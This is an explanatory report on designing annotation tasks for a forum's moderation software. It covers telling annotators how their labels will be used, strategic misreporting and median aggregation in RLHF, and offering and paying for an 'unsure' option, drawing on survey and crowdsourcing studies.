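Treiman and colleagues never told participants how the AI would learn. It might have learned which offers people find fair or the lowest offers they would accept, and each participant had to guess which. Annotators who compare AI answers lack similar information. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train AI systems, annotators choose the better of two outputs, and an algorithm uses their choices to infer a reward function, which scores how desirable each outcome is. This inference requires an assumption about how people choose.

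Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to bring people's choices closer to the algorithm's assumption. Their participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose route A moves three squares away from the destination and picks up two coins, for a total of −3 + 2 = −1. Route B moves three squares towards the destination and picks up nothing, for −3. Two common assumptions interpret the choice between them very differently:

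- *Partial return.* People compare the points earned so far. A is 2 points ahead, so the probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.
- *Regret.* People compare how far each route falls short of the best possible play. B does not fall short at all. A ends six squares further from the destination, which will cost six more points, less its lead of two, so it falls short by 4. The probability of choosing A is 1 / (1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.02.

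If people choose B because it is the wiser route, an algorithm that assumes partial return may conclude that they dislike coins.

The researchers taught every participant the point system, so the researchers knew the correct reward function and could see which assumption best predicted each group's answers. Showing each route's partial return or regret beside it moved answers towards whichever measure was shown, in groups of about 40. Training people to calculate one measure and choose by it also moved answers towards that measure, with ten people per group (p < 0.01 for both measures).

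Changing only the question had less effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people per group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05), while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them significantly towards regret. The tests treated each comparison as a separate observation, even though each person made many comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. In another version of the game, with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favour a third assumption, but the question moved answers significantly towards regret instead.

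Training people to follow partial return made their choices conform to it more closely, but the algorithm learned a worse reward function from them. The researchers attributed this to a technical problem with recovering rewards from such choices. When participants trained on regret moved to an unfamiliar game, their answers fitted regret no better than those of untrained people. The researchers suspect that the trained participants were tired.

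These assumptions differ only when people judge a sequence of decisions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most RLHF for language models concerns single answers, where they don't differ. The forum can still use the general idea. If its software will delete any comment labeled "insult", the forum can tell annotators this, since they can't learn it from the label's name alone. They can then choose the label based on whether the comment should be deleted.

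### Knowing whom the labels affect

In their second 2023 experiment, with 335 people, Treiman and colleagues tested whether it mattered who would face the AI that participants trained. One group was told that they would face it themselves, another that only other participants would, and a control group was again told nothing. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001 for each), and they did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.69), so people were not just trying to get better offers for themselves. Both training groups also accepted fewer fair offers, probably because of the $4 ones, whereas in the first experiment training affected only unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues add that participants may have hoped for a favour in return, since strangers might be training an AI that they themselves would face.

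*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) used a different game, in which one player, the "dictator", chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with a partner who had no say. All participants knew that an algorithm would learn from these choices and then make a final division with real money. Telling some of them that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future group did not change their behaviour. Nor did offering dictators a payment that depended on what the future group earned. Dictators chose fair divisions more often only when there was also a 50% chance that they would swap places with their partner for that later payment, and so could receive less if the algorithm divided the money selfishly.

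The two results conflict less than they seem to. Klockmann and colleagues' participants all knew they were training an algorithm, so the comparison isolates the effect of mentioning more people. The equivalent comparison in Treiman and colleagues' experiment is between the two training groups, and naming different beneficiaries made no detectable difference there either. The results do differ on self-interest, which affected the dictators but did not noticeably affect the responders, who received offers. One reason may be that responders already know what a bad offer feels like, whereas dictators have to imagine it.

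On the forum, this would mean that it matters who the annotators are. Members who label their own forum's comments could later be suspended by the software they helped train. Hired workers don't face that risk, so a sentence about "the people affected" may do little to change how they label. This is a guess based on games about dividing money, in which nobody accuses anyone of breaking a rule. Neither study tests whether annotators demand more certainty when a label leads to a penalty.

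Large projects may also weaken annotators' sense of responsibility. In a companion experiment, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) found that people chose more selfishly when they were one of many sources of the algorithm's training data. An annotator who knows that the forum is pooling answers from a thousand workers may feel that a single label hardly matters.

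Asking people to think harder about their judgements also has drawbacks. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of short texts and note which parts of their own background influenced each rating. The workers deliberated more slowly and considered other people's perspectives, but some of the reflection was emotionally demanding. There was no comparison group, so it's unclear from the study whether this reflection changed the ratings.

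### Knowing why the work matters

Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tested the effect of telling workers the purpose of an actual labelling job. They hired 2,471 workers from the United States and India on Mechanical Turk to click on the centre of every cell in medical images. The workers did not know they were in an experiment. A random third were told that they were helping researchers identify cancerous tumour cells, and were thanked for it. Another third got the same instructions, but with "objects of interest" in place of tumour cells and no reason for the work. The rest also read "objects of interest", but were warned that the requester would discard their labels.

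| | Tumour cells | No purpose given | Labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre (workers' average) | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

When workers believed they were helping cancer research, participation rose by about 4.6 percentage points, controlling for their country. The share who labelled five or more images rose by 8.5 points, even though the pay fell from 10 cents for the first image to 2 cents for later ones. Per-image accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, which is well within chance. There was weak evidence of an improvement in accuracy among American workers (3.9 points) and none among Indian workers.

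Telling people that their labels would be thrown away did reduce accuracy, by 7.2 points, without significantly reducing the number of images they labelled. This probably had little to do with a loss of meaning, because workers who heard the warning rated the task about as meaningful as those who heard no purpose at all. Workers who expect nobody to look at their labels have no reason to aim for the exact centre of a cell. (The true drop may be larger, since the least motivated people could leave before labelling anything.)

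Telling workers that their labels served a worthy purpose therefore led them to label more images, but not more accurately. The additional labels from each person may even be worse, as accuracy was about 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that people who labelled that many were working too fast or carelessly, so requesters who describe a worthy purpose to get more labels would do well to limit how many images each worker labels.

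Every cell in the task also had a known centre, so enthusiasm could affect how carefully workers clicked but not what counted as correct. The forum's task has no such known answers, and an enthusiastic annotator who wants to protect newcomers may find more insults in comments like "Classic Dave". The experiment does not rule out that kind of shift.

### When annotators try to move the result

An annotator who cares about the outcome and knows how the forum combines answers may get a result they prefer by answering dishonestly. Suppose the forum asks five annotators to score how insulting "Nice work, genius" is, from 0 to 1, and trains its software on the mean. Four give 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.4. The fifth believes the right score is 0.6.

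If the fifth annotator reports 0.6, the mean is (1.6 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.44. Reporting 1.0 instead gives (1.6 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.52, which is closer to the 0.6 this annotator wants. Raising the mean to 0.6 would take a report of 1.4, but the scale stops at 1, so the annotator's best option is to report 1.0.

The others can do the same. If everyone adjusts until nobody can gain by changing their report, the reported scores become 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The five people on the forum would appear to disagree strongly, even though their honest scores all lie between 0.2 and 0.6.

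Taking the median, the middle score, removes the incentive to exaggerate. The five honest scores in order are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so the median is 0.5. The fifth annotator would like it to be higher, but reporting 1.0 wouldn't change it, and reporting less than 0.5 would lower it. The reverse holds for anyone whose honest score is below the median, and someone whose score is the median already has the result they want.

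This argument needs single-peaked preferences, meaning that each annotator has one ideal result and likes other results less the further they are from it on either side. An annotator who wants the forum either to ban sarcasm firmly or to leave it alone, and who hates half-measures most, does not have such preferences. This annotator's honest score for the comment might be 1.0, but on seeing that the median will be 0.5, they might report 0 to pull it down to 0.3. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) covers the general case and shows that using the score at another fixed position, such as the lowest, also gives nobody a reason to lie. With an even number of annotators, the forum should use one of the two middle scores, because averaging them brings back the incentive to lie.

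The median ignores how far the other scores lie from the middle, and it can't replace a soft label when the forum needs to keep the whole spread of opinion.

RLHF is harder to protect from manipulation, because annotators influence many features of an AI's behaviour at once. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences can be manipulated. For one of them, they construct a case in which a single strategic annotator ruins the result for everyone. The annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and so gains influence over the other features.

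They also prove that if a method gives none of its *k* annotators any reason to lie, then in the worst case it achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or a fifth with five annotators. The proof uses a classic theorem that any voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Following one voter can be terrible for the others, and the two options may both be bad.

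Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions about which behaviours the AI can learn. They estimate each annotator's reward function separately, combine the estimates with a median, and choose the behaviour that does best in the worst case that the uncertainty in these estimates allows. Annotators can still gain a little by lying, but the gain shrinks with more data. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) is about workers who give feedback over many rounds and may lie to gain influence or pay. Its mechanism encourages honest reports while keeping the total loss after *T* rounds to the order of √*T*, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

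These results show what a calculating annotator could do. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls annotators "strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule", but the work it cites establishes an incentive to misreport, not how often people act on it. A worker who is paid a few cents per comment and will never visit the forum has little reason to misreport. The participants in Treiman and colleagues' 2025 experiments had a motive and an obvious profitable strategy, but still rejected unfair offers. Misreporting seems a more serious danger when members label comments from their own forum, especially if they have opinions about the rule and know one another well enough to predict one another's scores.

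### Whether to tell annotators

One reason for disclosure is consent, which would matter even if disclosure had no effect on the labels. People cannot meaningfully consent to a use they know nothing about, and a reasonable person might refuse some uses. An annotator may be happy to help a forum warn people about rude comments, but unwilling to train software that suspends those people or that an employer could use to monitor staff messages. The survey of Mechanical Turk workers found that many want to know how their labels will be used. Workers can choose freely only if they are told before they accept the job and can leave without losing much.

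Some projects ask annotators for limited consent. *MultivationBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models infer people's motives, told its annotators that their responses would be used in the research and reported in an academic publication, and each annotator explicitly agreed. That covers the immediate use, but an annotator would still not know whether someone could later train a commercial product on the labels. A requester who doesn't know either should say so.

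Klockmann and colleagues told participants that they were training a real algorithm, and linked this disclosure to the European Union's 2021 proposal for regulating AI. But the passage they quote is about telling people that they are interacting with an AI system. An annotator who labels comments on an ordinary web page is not clearly interacting with one, even if the labels are later used to train one.

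Consent also requires the stated purpose to be true. Chandler and Kapelner told workers that their labels would assist medical researchers, but the images were lookalikes edited for an experiment on motivation. Those workers earned an average of $1.34 an hour, against $1.41 for workers who were told no purpose, because more of them kept working as the pay fell. A requester can therefore get people to work for less by inventing a good cause.

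However, telling annotators less may keep them from steering the labels or trying to please. If the forum says it wants to "clean up" its discussions, annotators may infer that it wants more violation labels and supply them. Results from Treiman and colleagues' games suggest that even a neutral mention of AI training can change how people behave.

But annotators who aren't told the context guess at it. One of Chandler and Kapelner's workers, who had been told only about "objects of interest", commented, "I assumed the 'objects' were cells". Forum annotators who aren't told the penalty will guess at that too. Giving them all the same statement may still bias the labels, but the forum will at least know what every annotator read.

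Not every change in the labels is a distortion. Treiman and colleagues treat people's behaviour without the training message as the baseline and worry about departures from it, but accepting $2 from a stranger is poor evidence that someone wants an AI to offer people $2. If the aim is to learn how an AI should behave, the answers of people who knew about the training may be more relevant. The same applies to the forum's normative question, because annotators who don't know about the penalty are judging a different situation. For a factual question, how the labels will be used should not affect the answer, so any shift is a problem.

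The forum can tell annotators how their labels will be used and still address most of the concern about steering them. It can describe the use before people accept the job, leave reminders off the labeling screens, and omit the result it hopes for. If it fears that annotators will exaggerate their scores, using the median is better protection than hiding how scores are combined. None of these measures has been directly tested on labels, but they all take little effort.

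### Writing the context statement

A useful statement covers what the software will do, what can happen to the people whose comments it judges, and whether a human checks the result. It also mentions any other planned use of the labels and explains how to decline. Annotators then need to know how much of this should affect their answers, because otherwise each will decide that alone. For the factual question, the forum could write:

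> We will use your answers to train software that flags comments for our moderators. A moderator reads each flagged comment and decides whether to act. Please tell us only whether the comment mocks a member. You do not need to consider whether the author deserves a penalty. We will not use your answers for anything else without asking you. If you would rather not contribute, you can leave at any time, and we will pay you for what you have done.

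The normative question needs a different statement, because here the penalty is part of what annotators are judging:

> We will use your answers to train software that enforces our rule, "Do not insult other members". When the software finds a violation, it suspends the author for a week without a moderator's review. The author can appeal. Please decide whether this comment breaks the rule, knowing that this is the penalty. We have no target for the number of violations. We will not use your answers for anything else without asking you. If you would rather not contribute, you can leave at any time, and we will pay you for the work you have done.

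Both statements are accurate only if the forum keeps its promises. If the moderators later drop the human review, the statement for the factual question becomes false, and people who agreed to help flag comments will have trained software that punishes members automatically. The forum should ask for their agreement again before it makes that change.

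## Offering an unsure option and what annotators do with it

The forum's task is a forced choice because annotators must label every comment as exactly one of "insult", "criticism" or "neither". An unsure option would let them decline to choose. It might reduce blind guessing, or it might let tired workers skip comments they could have labeled. Survey researchers have argued about this since at least the 1970s, but few people have tested it in annotation tasks.

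### What "unsure" can mean

An annotator may want to click "unsure" for at least five reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| What the annotator means | Example from the forum | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| I don't know enough | "What a numpty", read by someone who has never met the word | An annotator who knows British slang |
| I can't read the item | "Honestly, you are such a", cut off in copying | The full comment |
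| The instructions don't settle it | "The moderators here are clowns" | A clearer rule |
| Two labels fit | "You're an idiot, and step two of your guide deletes people's files" | A label for both |
| No label fits | "I know where you live" | A label for threats |

(Strictly, the threat could go under "neither", but it would then sit among harmless remarks about the weather.)

If one button covers all five reasons, the moderators can learn very little from 60 unsure answers in 1,000, because the count would be the same whether they needed new annotators or a new rule.

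Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used separate labels for two of the reasons an annotator might not give a verdict, indecision and unreadable text. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in papers on language technology. They labelled each use "annoying" or "legitimate", "unsure" if they could not decide, or "garbled" if the software that extracted the text had left it unreadable. Neither annotator chose "garbled" for 989 of the 1,000 uses. Indecision was much more common. Of the 752 uses from 2026 papers, one annotator gave no verdict on 67 and the other gave none on 104. If one label had covered both reasons, the researchers could not have told how many of these cases came from faulty software. When they calculated how often the phrase annoys people, they left out the garbled items but kept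 the unsure ones, which is sensible because an undecided annotator has still read the sentence.

The benefit is clearer in *CrossRE* (Bassignana and Plank, 2022), a dataset of relations between named things, such as a company and its founder. Its main annotator, a linguist, had two tick boxes, one for ambiguous grammar in the sentence and one for low confidence in the relation or its label. Of the 277 ticks for grammar, 169 were in texts about music. Of the 447 ticks for low confidence, 364 were in texts about artificial intelligence and natural science, where an expert would have known more than a linguist. A single box would have marked all three subjects as difficult without showing that only two of them needed an expert.

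Designers can also ask about each label separately. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed people images of digits and had them answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. This takes ten answers per image, but it lets annotators indicate that two labels fit, that none does, or which digit they are unsure about.

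The forum would need only two questions: whether the comment insults a member, and whether it criticises what a member wrote or did. Annotators could answer yes to both or no to both. Beside "yes" and "no", each question could offer:

- I don't know enough to tell what this comment means.
- The comment is unreadable or incomplete.
- The instructions don't settle this.

A box marked "Something else is wrong with this comment" would catch the threats.

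Eckman and colleagues describe what survey researchers call motivated misreporting, in which respondents who learn that a "yes" brings follow-up questions start to answer "no". Annotators may likewise start to guess if they learn that "unsure" brings a second screen asking for the reason. Each reason for being unsure should therefore be its own option that takes one click, like the other answers.

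### The dispute over "don't know" in surveys

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tested an unsure option in 1974 as part of the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) reports the results of this test and a 1982 repeat. Interviewers asked half the respondents whether local courts dealt too harshly or not harshly enough with criminals. For the other half, they added "or don't you think you have enough information about the courts to say?" About 1,500 people took part each time.

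| | 1974, standard | 1974, option added | 1982, standard | 1982, option added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "don't know" | 6.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% | 14.4% |
| Answered "not harshly enough", among those who gave an opinion | 84% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

In 1974, about 22% of people gave an opinion only if they weren't offered an unsure option. The balance of opinion among the rest barely changed.

Some survey researchers would say that those 22% had no real opinion, and that the standard question made them invent one. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) provides the most striking evidence for this view. The researchers asked people about three made-up public issues, and a substantial number offered opinions anyway. They attribute this largely to pressure from the way interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" answers. A forum annotator who has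 never seen the word "numpty" but must still choose a label is in much the same position.

Others argue that many people who say "don't know" have an opinion but are satisficing, avoiding the work of forming an answer. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) analysed nine experiments from three household surveys. No-opinion options most attracted respondents with the least education, which the researchers used as a measure of cognitive skill. *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (Elkjær and Wlezien, 2024) summarises the conclusion that the option discourages people from doing the mental work and shrinks the usable sample without making the remaining answers better.

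The link with education is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with less schooling may know less about the topic and say so. The link also did not appear in the 1974 courts experiment, where 32% of people who had not finished high school took the option when interviewers offered it, compared with 33% of people who had gone beyond high school.

Comparing the 1974 figures with and without the "don't know" option gives better support for the satisficing view. Adding the option lowered "not harshly enough" by 17.6 percentage points and the other opinions by 4.6. So roughly 79% of the people who switched to "don't know" would otherwise have said "not harshly enough", close to the 84% among everyone who gave an opinion. Random guesses would have split about evenly. Most of these people therefore seem to have had a leaning, although people without one could also have repeated what everyone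 else was saying about the courts.

Elkjær and Wlezien write that after 2002 it became "conventional wisdom" that the option mainly invites satisficing, and many survey organisations leave it out. In their own online experiment, including the option changed their estimates of public opinion, which challenges this practice. The debate is unresolved, and both sides may be right about different respondents to the same question.

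### Tests on labels

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving labeling through social science insights*, ran the main experiment on labels. They recruited 1,007 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and each person labelled the same 20 tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. There were three wordings:

- one question with all three labels;
- a question about hate speech, followed after a "no" by one about offensive language;
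- a question about offensive language, followed after a "yes" by one about hate speech.

Each wording came with and without a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues report that half of the annotators had the option, that fewer than 3% chose it, and that it did not affect the overall distribution of labels. Three percent would be about 300 of the roughly 10,000 answers.

The unchanged distribution is less informative than the low use of "don't know" and adds little to it, because so few answers could hardly have changed the distribution. Even if every "don't know" had replaced a "hate speech" label, the share of that label would have fallen by only about three points. Other features of the task had much larger effects. In *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, a set of slides on the same experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues report that annotators called one group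 of tweets hate speech 51% of the time when less hateful tweets came first, and 33% of the time when more hateful ones did.

However, annotators who make little effort may also rarely choose "don't know", because clicking "neither" is just as easy and looks more like work. Labeling twenty tweets also takes only a few minutes, so the experiment cannot show what people do hours into a long job.

The 3% also doesn't carry over to other tasks. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators withheld a verdict on 9% and 14% of the recent uses they read. They were judging their own annoyance, so they can't have lacked knowledge, and as researchers on the project they had no employer to impress. In Pavlovic and colleagues' study, an average of 14% of annotators were unsure about at least one digit per image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For computer-generated images designed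 to be ambiguous, the average was 42%. Asking ten questions per image inflates both figures by giving people many chances to be unsure, but the format was the same for both collections, so the threefold difference suggests that people used the option more when they had more reason to.

Those unsure answers also helped identify images that were hard for AI models. Pavlovic and colleagues trained small models on the majority label alone, and the models were less confident about images that more annotators were unsure about. The rank correlations were between −0.34 and −0.47, where −1 would mean the two orderings were exactly reversed.

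Bassignana and Plank report a similar but rougher result. Their linguist ticked the low-confidence box for about 10% of relations in texts on artificial intelligence, 4% in natural science and at most 1% in news, politics, music and literature. According to Eckman and colleagues, the model that Bassignana and Plank tested also performed worse in the genres with more uncertainty. Hard vocabulary or a shortage of suitable labels could explain both the linguist's uncertainty and the model's weaker performance. The two technical subjects also had more relations labelled "related to", a catch-all category the linguist used when none of the other 16 labels fitted, which is consistent with a shortage of labels.

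### Workers who hide what they know

People may also say "don't know" because they are afraid of being wrong. Researchers can detect this with factual questions. Suppose 50% of people answer a four-option question correctly and 20% say "don't know". The researchers then ask a second random group the same question without the "don't know" option. If 55% answer correctly, a quarter of the 20% who would have said "don't know" got it right, as expected from guessing. If 62% answer correctly, 12 out of every 20 of them got it right, so many must have known the answer.

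In a live-interview experiment, Luskin and Bullock (2011) found no sign that people who answered "don't know" to questions about politics were hiding knowledge. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated the experiment on three online platforms and got the same result on the Cooperative Congressional Election Study and Google Surveys. On Mechanical Turk, however, workers answered "don't know" when they had some knowledge of the answer. Brown and Pope attribute this to the attention checks and other quality controls that these workers regularly face, which teach them to avoid errors.

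This explanation is plausible but less certain than the difference itself, because users of the three platforms also differ in other ways. Requesters on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work they consider wrong, so a worker who is 70% sure of an answer may choose the unsure option instead of risking it. *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge* (2015) suggests that such caution is unusual among survey respondents, since their "don't know" answers reflected even less knowledge than wrong answers did.

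Caution among Mechanical Turk workers matters for labelling because many annotators are recruited there, including those in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment on rules. But Prolific workers also face checks, and very few in Beck and colleagues' experiment chose "don't know", possibly because "Is this tweet offensive?" feels more like a matter of opinion than a political quiz question, which workers can get wrong. If so, the forum should expect annotators to choose "unsure" out of caution more often on factual questions, especially if it tells them that it will check their answers. How it pays for unsure answers will also affect how often annotators give them.

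### How a tentative finding became a general claim

In 2024, Eckman and colleagues drew on the experiment by Beck and colleagues and Bassignana and Plank's dataset. They wrote that "these preliminary results suggest" that an unsure option gives helpful information and does not encourage satisficing in labelling. Two years later, Pavlovic and colleagues cited only Eckman and colleagues to justify their own unsure option, and stated without the original hedging that it "does not encourage satisficing".

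No new evidence had appeared in the meantime, and only half of the existing evidence bears on satisficing. Bassignana and Plank's linguist had to choose a label even when ticking the unsure box, so expressing doubt took an extra click and saved no effort. Their dataset also has no comparison without the box, and nearly all of the ticks come from one person. The only remaining evidence on satisficing is a single experiment with 20 tweets per person, in which hardly anyone used the option. Pavlovic and colleagues offered the option to everyone, so their study adds evidence that unsure answers are informative but none about what annotators would have done without the option.

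The general claim may still be true. A split-sample test of the "unsure" option on a long task would check it directly, by comparing annotators' accuracy and time on clear items as the hours pass. Annotators who chose "unsure" would also give their best guess. If their guesses on clear items were mostly right, the project would be losing good labels by offering the option.

### When to offer it, and signs of misuse

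An unsure option is most useful when somebody will act on it, for example when a moderator reads the comments that annotators could not label, or the forum uses their reasons to repair its instructions. It is also useful when annotators may lack the language or background to understand an item, because a forced label is then close to a random guess but looks like a judgement. It is less useful if the forum will discard unsure comments, since it would then lose the borderline cases that are most useful for training its software.

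If every comment needs a label, the forum can follow Bassignana and Plank by requiring annotators to choose one and giving them a box to tick when they are unsure. Annotators can't use the box to avoid choosing, and their useful guesses are still recorded. They will still choose some labels only because they have to, but the forum can look for these among the comments marked unsure.

Three patterns suggest that annotators are misusing the option. None of them is proof, and no study has tested them as detectors of misuse.

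*Use rises over a session.* Eckman and colleagues expect bored or tired annotators to say "don't know" more often, as survey respondents do. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) shows how to look for such changes by tracking three annotators of tweets batch by batch. They increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on those they agreed on, so speed alone is a poor warning sign. The forum should present comments in random order, because a run of hard ones could look like fatigue. It can also repeat some early comments later without telling annotators which, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did with 40 early items from each batch. An annotator who labels a comment confidently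 in the first hour but calls it unclear in the third isn't responding to a harder comment.

*A few annotators account for most unsure answers.* Suppose 20 annotators each label a random 200 comments. If 18 are unsure about 3% of their comments and two are unsure about 30%, those two give more than half of all the unsure answers (120 out of 228). They may be saving effort, or they may be the only two who don't know British slang. Their stated reasons and their labels on the other 70% will help show which explanation is right.

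*Annotators use the unsure option on easy check items.* Nobody who has read the instructions should be unsure about "You are an idiot." Pavlovic and colleagues included three unmistakable digits in their task and excluded anyone who got one wrong. The forum should be slower to dismiss people for answering "unsure" on a check, because fear of such checks may drive careful workers to choose that option.

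How to respond to annotators who often answer "don't know" depends on why they do it. Eckman and colleagues suggest reminding them that the task is important, which might help someone who has stopped trying. But someone who is afraid of mistakes may take the reminder as another warning and label even less. The forum could instead ask both kinds of annotator for their best guess on a few comments they had skipped, and tell them beforehand that wrong guesses will not count against them.

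## Paying for unsure answers and counting them

How often annotators choose "unsure" depends partly on what they earn by choosing it. Suppose the forum pays 1 cent for a correct label, nothing for a wrong one and *s* cents for "unsure". An annotator who believes a label is correct with probability *c* expects to earn *c* cents by giving it and *s* cents by choosing "unsure". An annotator who only wants to earn the most money will therefore give the label when *c* is greater than *s* and choose "unsure" otherwise.

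If "unsure" pays nothing, even a wild guess is worth making, but if it pays as much as a correct label, answering is never worth the risk. When it pays 75% as much (*s* = 0.75), an annotator who is 60% sure that "Nice work, genius" is an insult clicks "unsure", while one who is 80% sure labels it an insult.

To pay this way, the forum has to know which labels are correct. *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option* (Ding and Zhou, 2016) suggests counting a label as correct if it matches the aggregated label. That makes sense when most people get the answer right, but on a contested comment it pays annotators for predicting the majority. An annotator who is certain that "Nice work, genius" is an insult, but expects most others to miss the sarcasm, would earn more by labeling it criticism.

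The usual alternative is to hide some items with known answers among the rest and base a bonus on those. But Shah and Zhou (2014) point out in *Double or Nothing* that if the forum adds up the payments for each item, it will pay people generously for doing no work. At *s* = 0.75, someone who clicks "unsure" every time earns three-quarters of the maximum bonus.

### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou propose multiplying the bonus instead. In their example, the requester hides three known-answer items in the task, wants workers to skip anything they are less than 50% sure of, and pays a bonus of at most 80 cents:

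- The bonus starts at 10 cents.
- Each correct answer to a known-answer item doubles it.
- Each "I'm not sure" on such an item leaves it unchanged.
- A single wrong answer to one sets it to zero.

Three correct answers therefore earn 80 cents, two correct answers and a skip earn 40, and three skips earn 10.

Suppose a worker has built the bonus up to 20 cents and believes their next answer has probability *p* of being correct. Skipping keeps the 20 cents. Answering gives 40 cents if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 40*p* cents on average, which is more than 20 only if *p* is above 0.5. This threshold is the same for any bonus size. For a different threshold *T*, each correct answer multiplies the bonus by 1/*T*, and the starting bonus is the maximum times *T*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of known-answer items. With *T* = 0.75, the bonus starts at 33.75 cents and grows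 by a third with each correct answer.

Multiplying makes idleness pay much less, as this comparison for *T* = 0.75 and two possible labels shows.

| Behaviour on the three known-answer items | Adding payments | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| "Unsure" every time | 60 cents | 33.75 cents |
| Random guesses (average) | 40 cents | 10 cents |

Shah and Zhou prove that no rule gentler than losing the whole bonus for one mistake satisfies two conditions. First, workers must earn the most by answering when their confidence is above *T* and skipping when it is below. Second, workers who attempt at least one known-answer item and get every attempted one wrong must earn no bonus.

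The proof starts from a worker whose confidence in one item is exactly *T*. This worker must expect the same from answering as from skipping, whatever happened on the other items:

*T* × (pay if correct) + (1 − *T*) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

Under the condition on wrong answers, a worker who gets one item wrong and skips the rest receives no bonus. When the equation is applied to one of the skipped items, its right-hand side, the pay for skipping, is therefore zero. Payments can't be negative, so both payments on the left must also be zero. Repeating this argument item by item shows that one error must reduce the bonus to zero even if every other answer is correct. With "pay if wrong" equal to zero, a correct answer must pay 1/*T* times as much as a skip to satisfy the equation.

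Shah and Zhou also show that a requester has to pay something to people who skip every question, because otherwise someone who knew none of the answers would do better by guessing.

They tested the idea on Mechanical Turk in 2013 with nine tasks, from recognising the Golden Gate Bridge to transcribing speech. Thirty-five workers did each task under each of three schemes, for 945 completed tasks in total. The first scheme had no unsure option and paid a fixed amount for each correct known-answer item. The second used the multiplying rule, and the third added levels of confidence.

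Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted when they could skip. That could be only because they skipped the hard ones, so Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most cases the vote was wrong less often under the multiplying rule than under the ordinary scheme, and in many cases at most half as often. The total cost under the multiplying rule was about the same or lower.

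The argument for this exact payment rule depends on the proof, because the experiment introduced the unsure option and the new payment together and so can't show how much the multiplying contributed. Shah and Zhou also don't expect moderately different amounts to change the results much, since workers encountered the rule only briefly and for little money.

The requester learns more from the version with levels of confidence. In the bridge task, a correct answer marked "absolutely sure" raised the bonus by 50% and a wrong one removed it. A correct answer marked "moderately sure" raised it by 40% and a wrong one halved it. Under those terms, a worker should skip a question when less than about 56% confident and choose "absolutely sure" only when more than about 83% confident. Across the tasks, answers that workers marked with more confidence were more often correct.

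The forum's main difficulty is finding items to check. The proof assumes that the known-answer items are a random sample of all items. But the forum can check only clear comments, because it knows the right label for "You are an idiot" and not for "Classic Dave". Annotators who notice this have no financial reason to be honest about their doubts over "Classic Dave", even though the forum most needs to know about doubts over comments like this.

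The rule may also discourage cautious people from answering. Someone with a bonus of 40 cents who is 60% sure of the last known-answer item would average 48 cents by answering, but many people would rather keep the 40. Shah and Zhou reply that workers do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so good and bad luck soon even out. They also extend the rule to workers who dislike risk, but the requester would have to know how much those workers dislike it. Mechanical Turk workers who already hide what they know for fear of errors seem likely to skip more items than the theory predicts.

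### When the option saves money

Even honest unsure answers cost the forum money without giving it a label. Ding and Zhou worked out when they are worth it. In their model, annotators choose between two labels, the majority wins, and each person costs the same whether they label the item or click "unsure". Let μ be the mean accuracy of everyone the forum might ask, *T* the threshold above which people answer, and η the share of people above it. The number of people needed for a reliable majority then grows roughly in proportion to

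- 1 / (2μ − 1)² without the unsure option;
- 1 / ((2*T* − 1)² η) with it.

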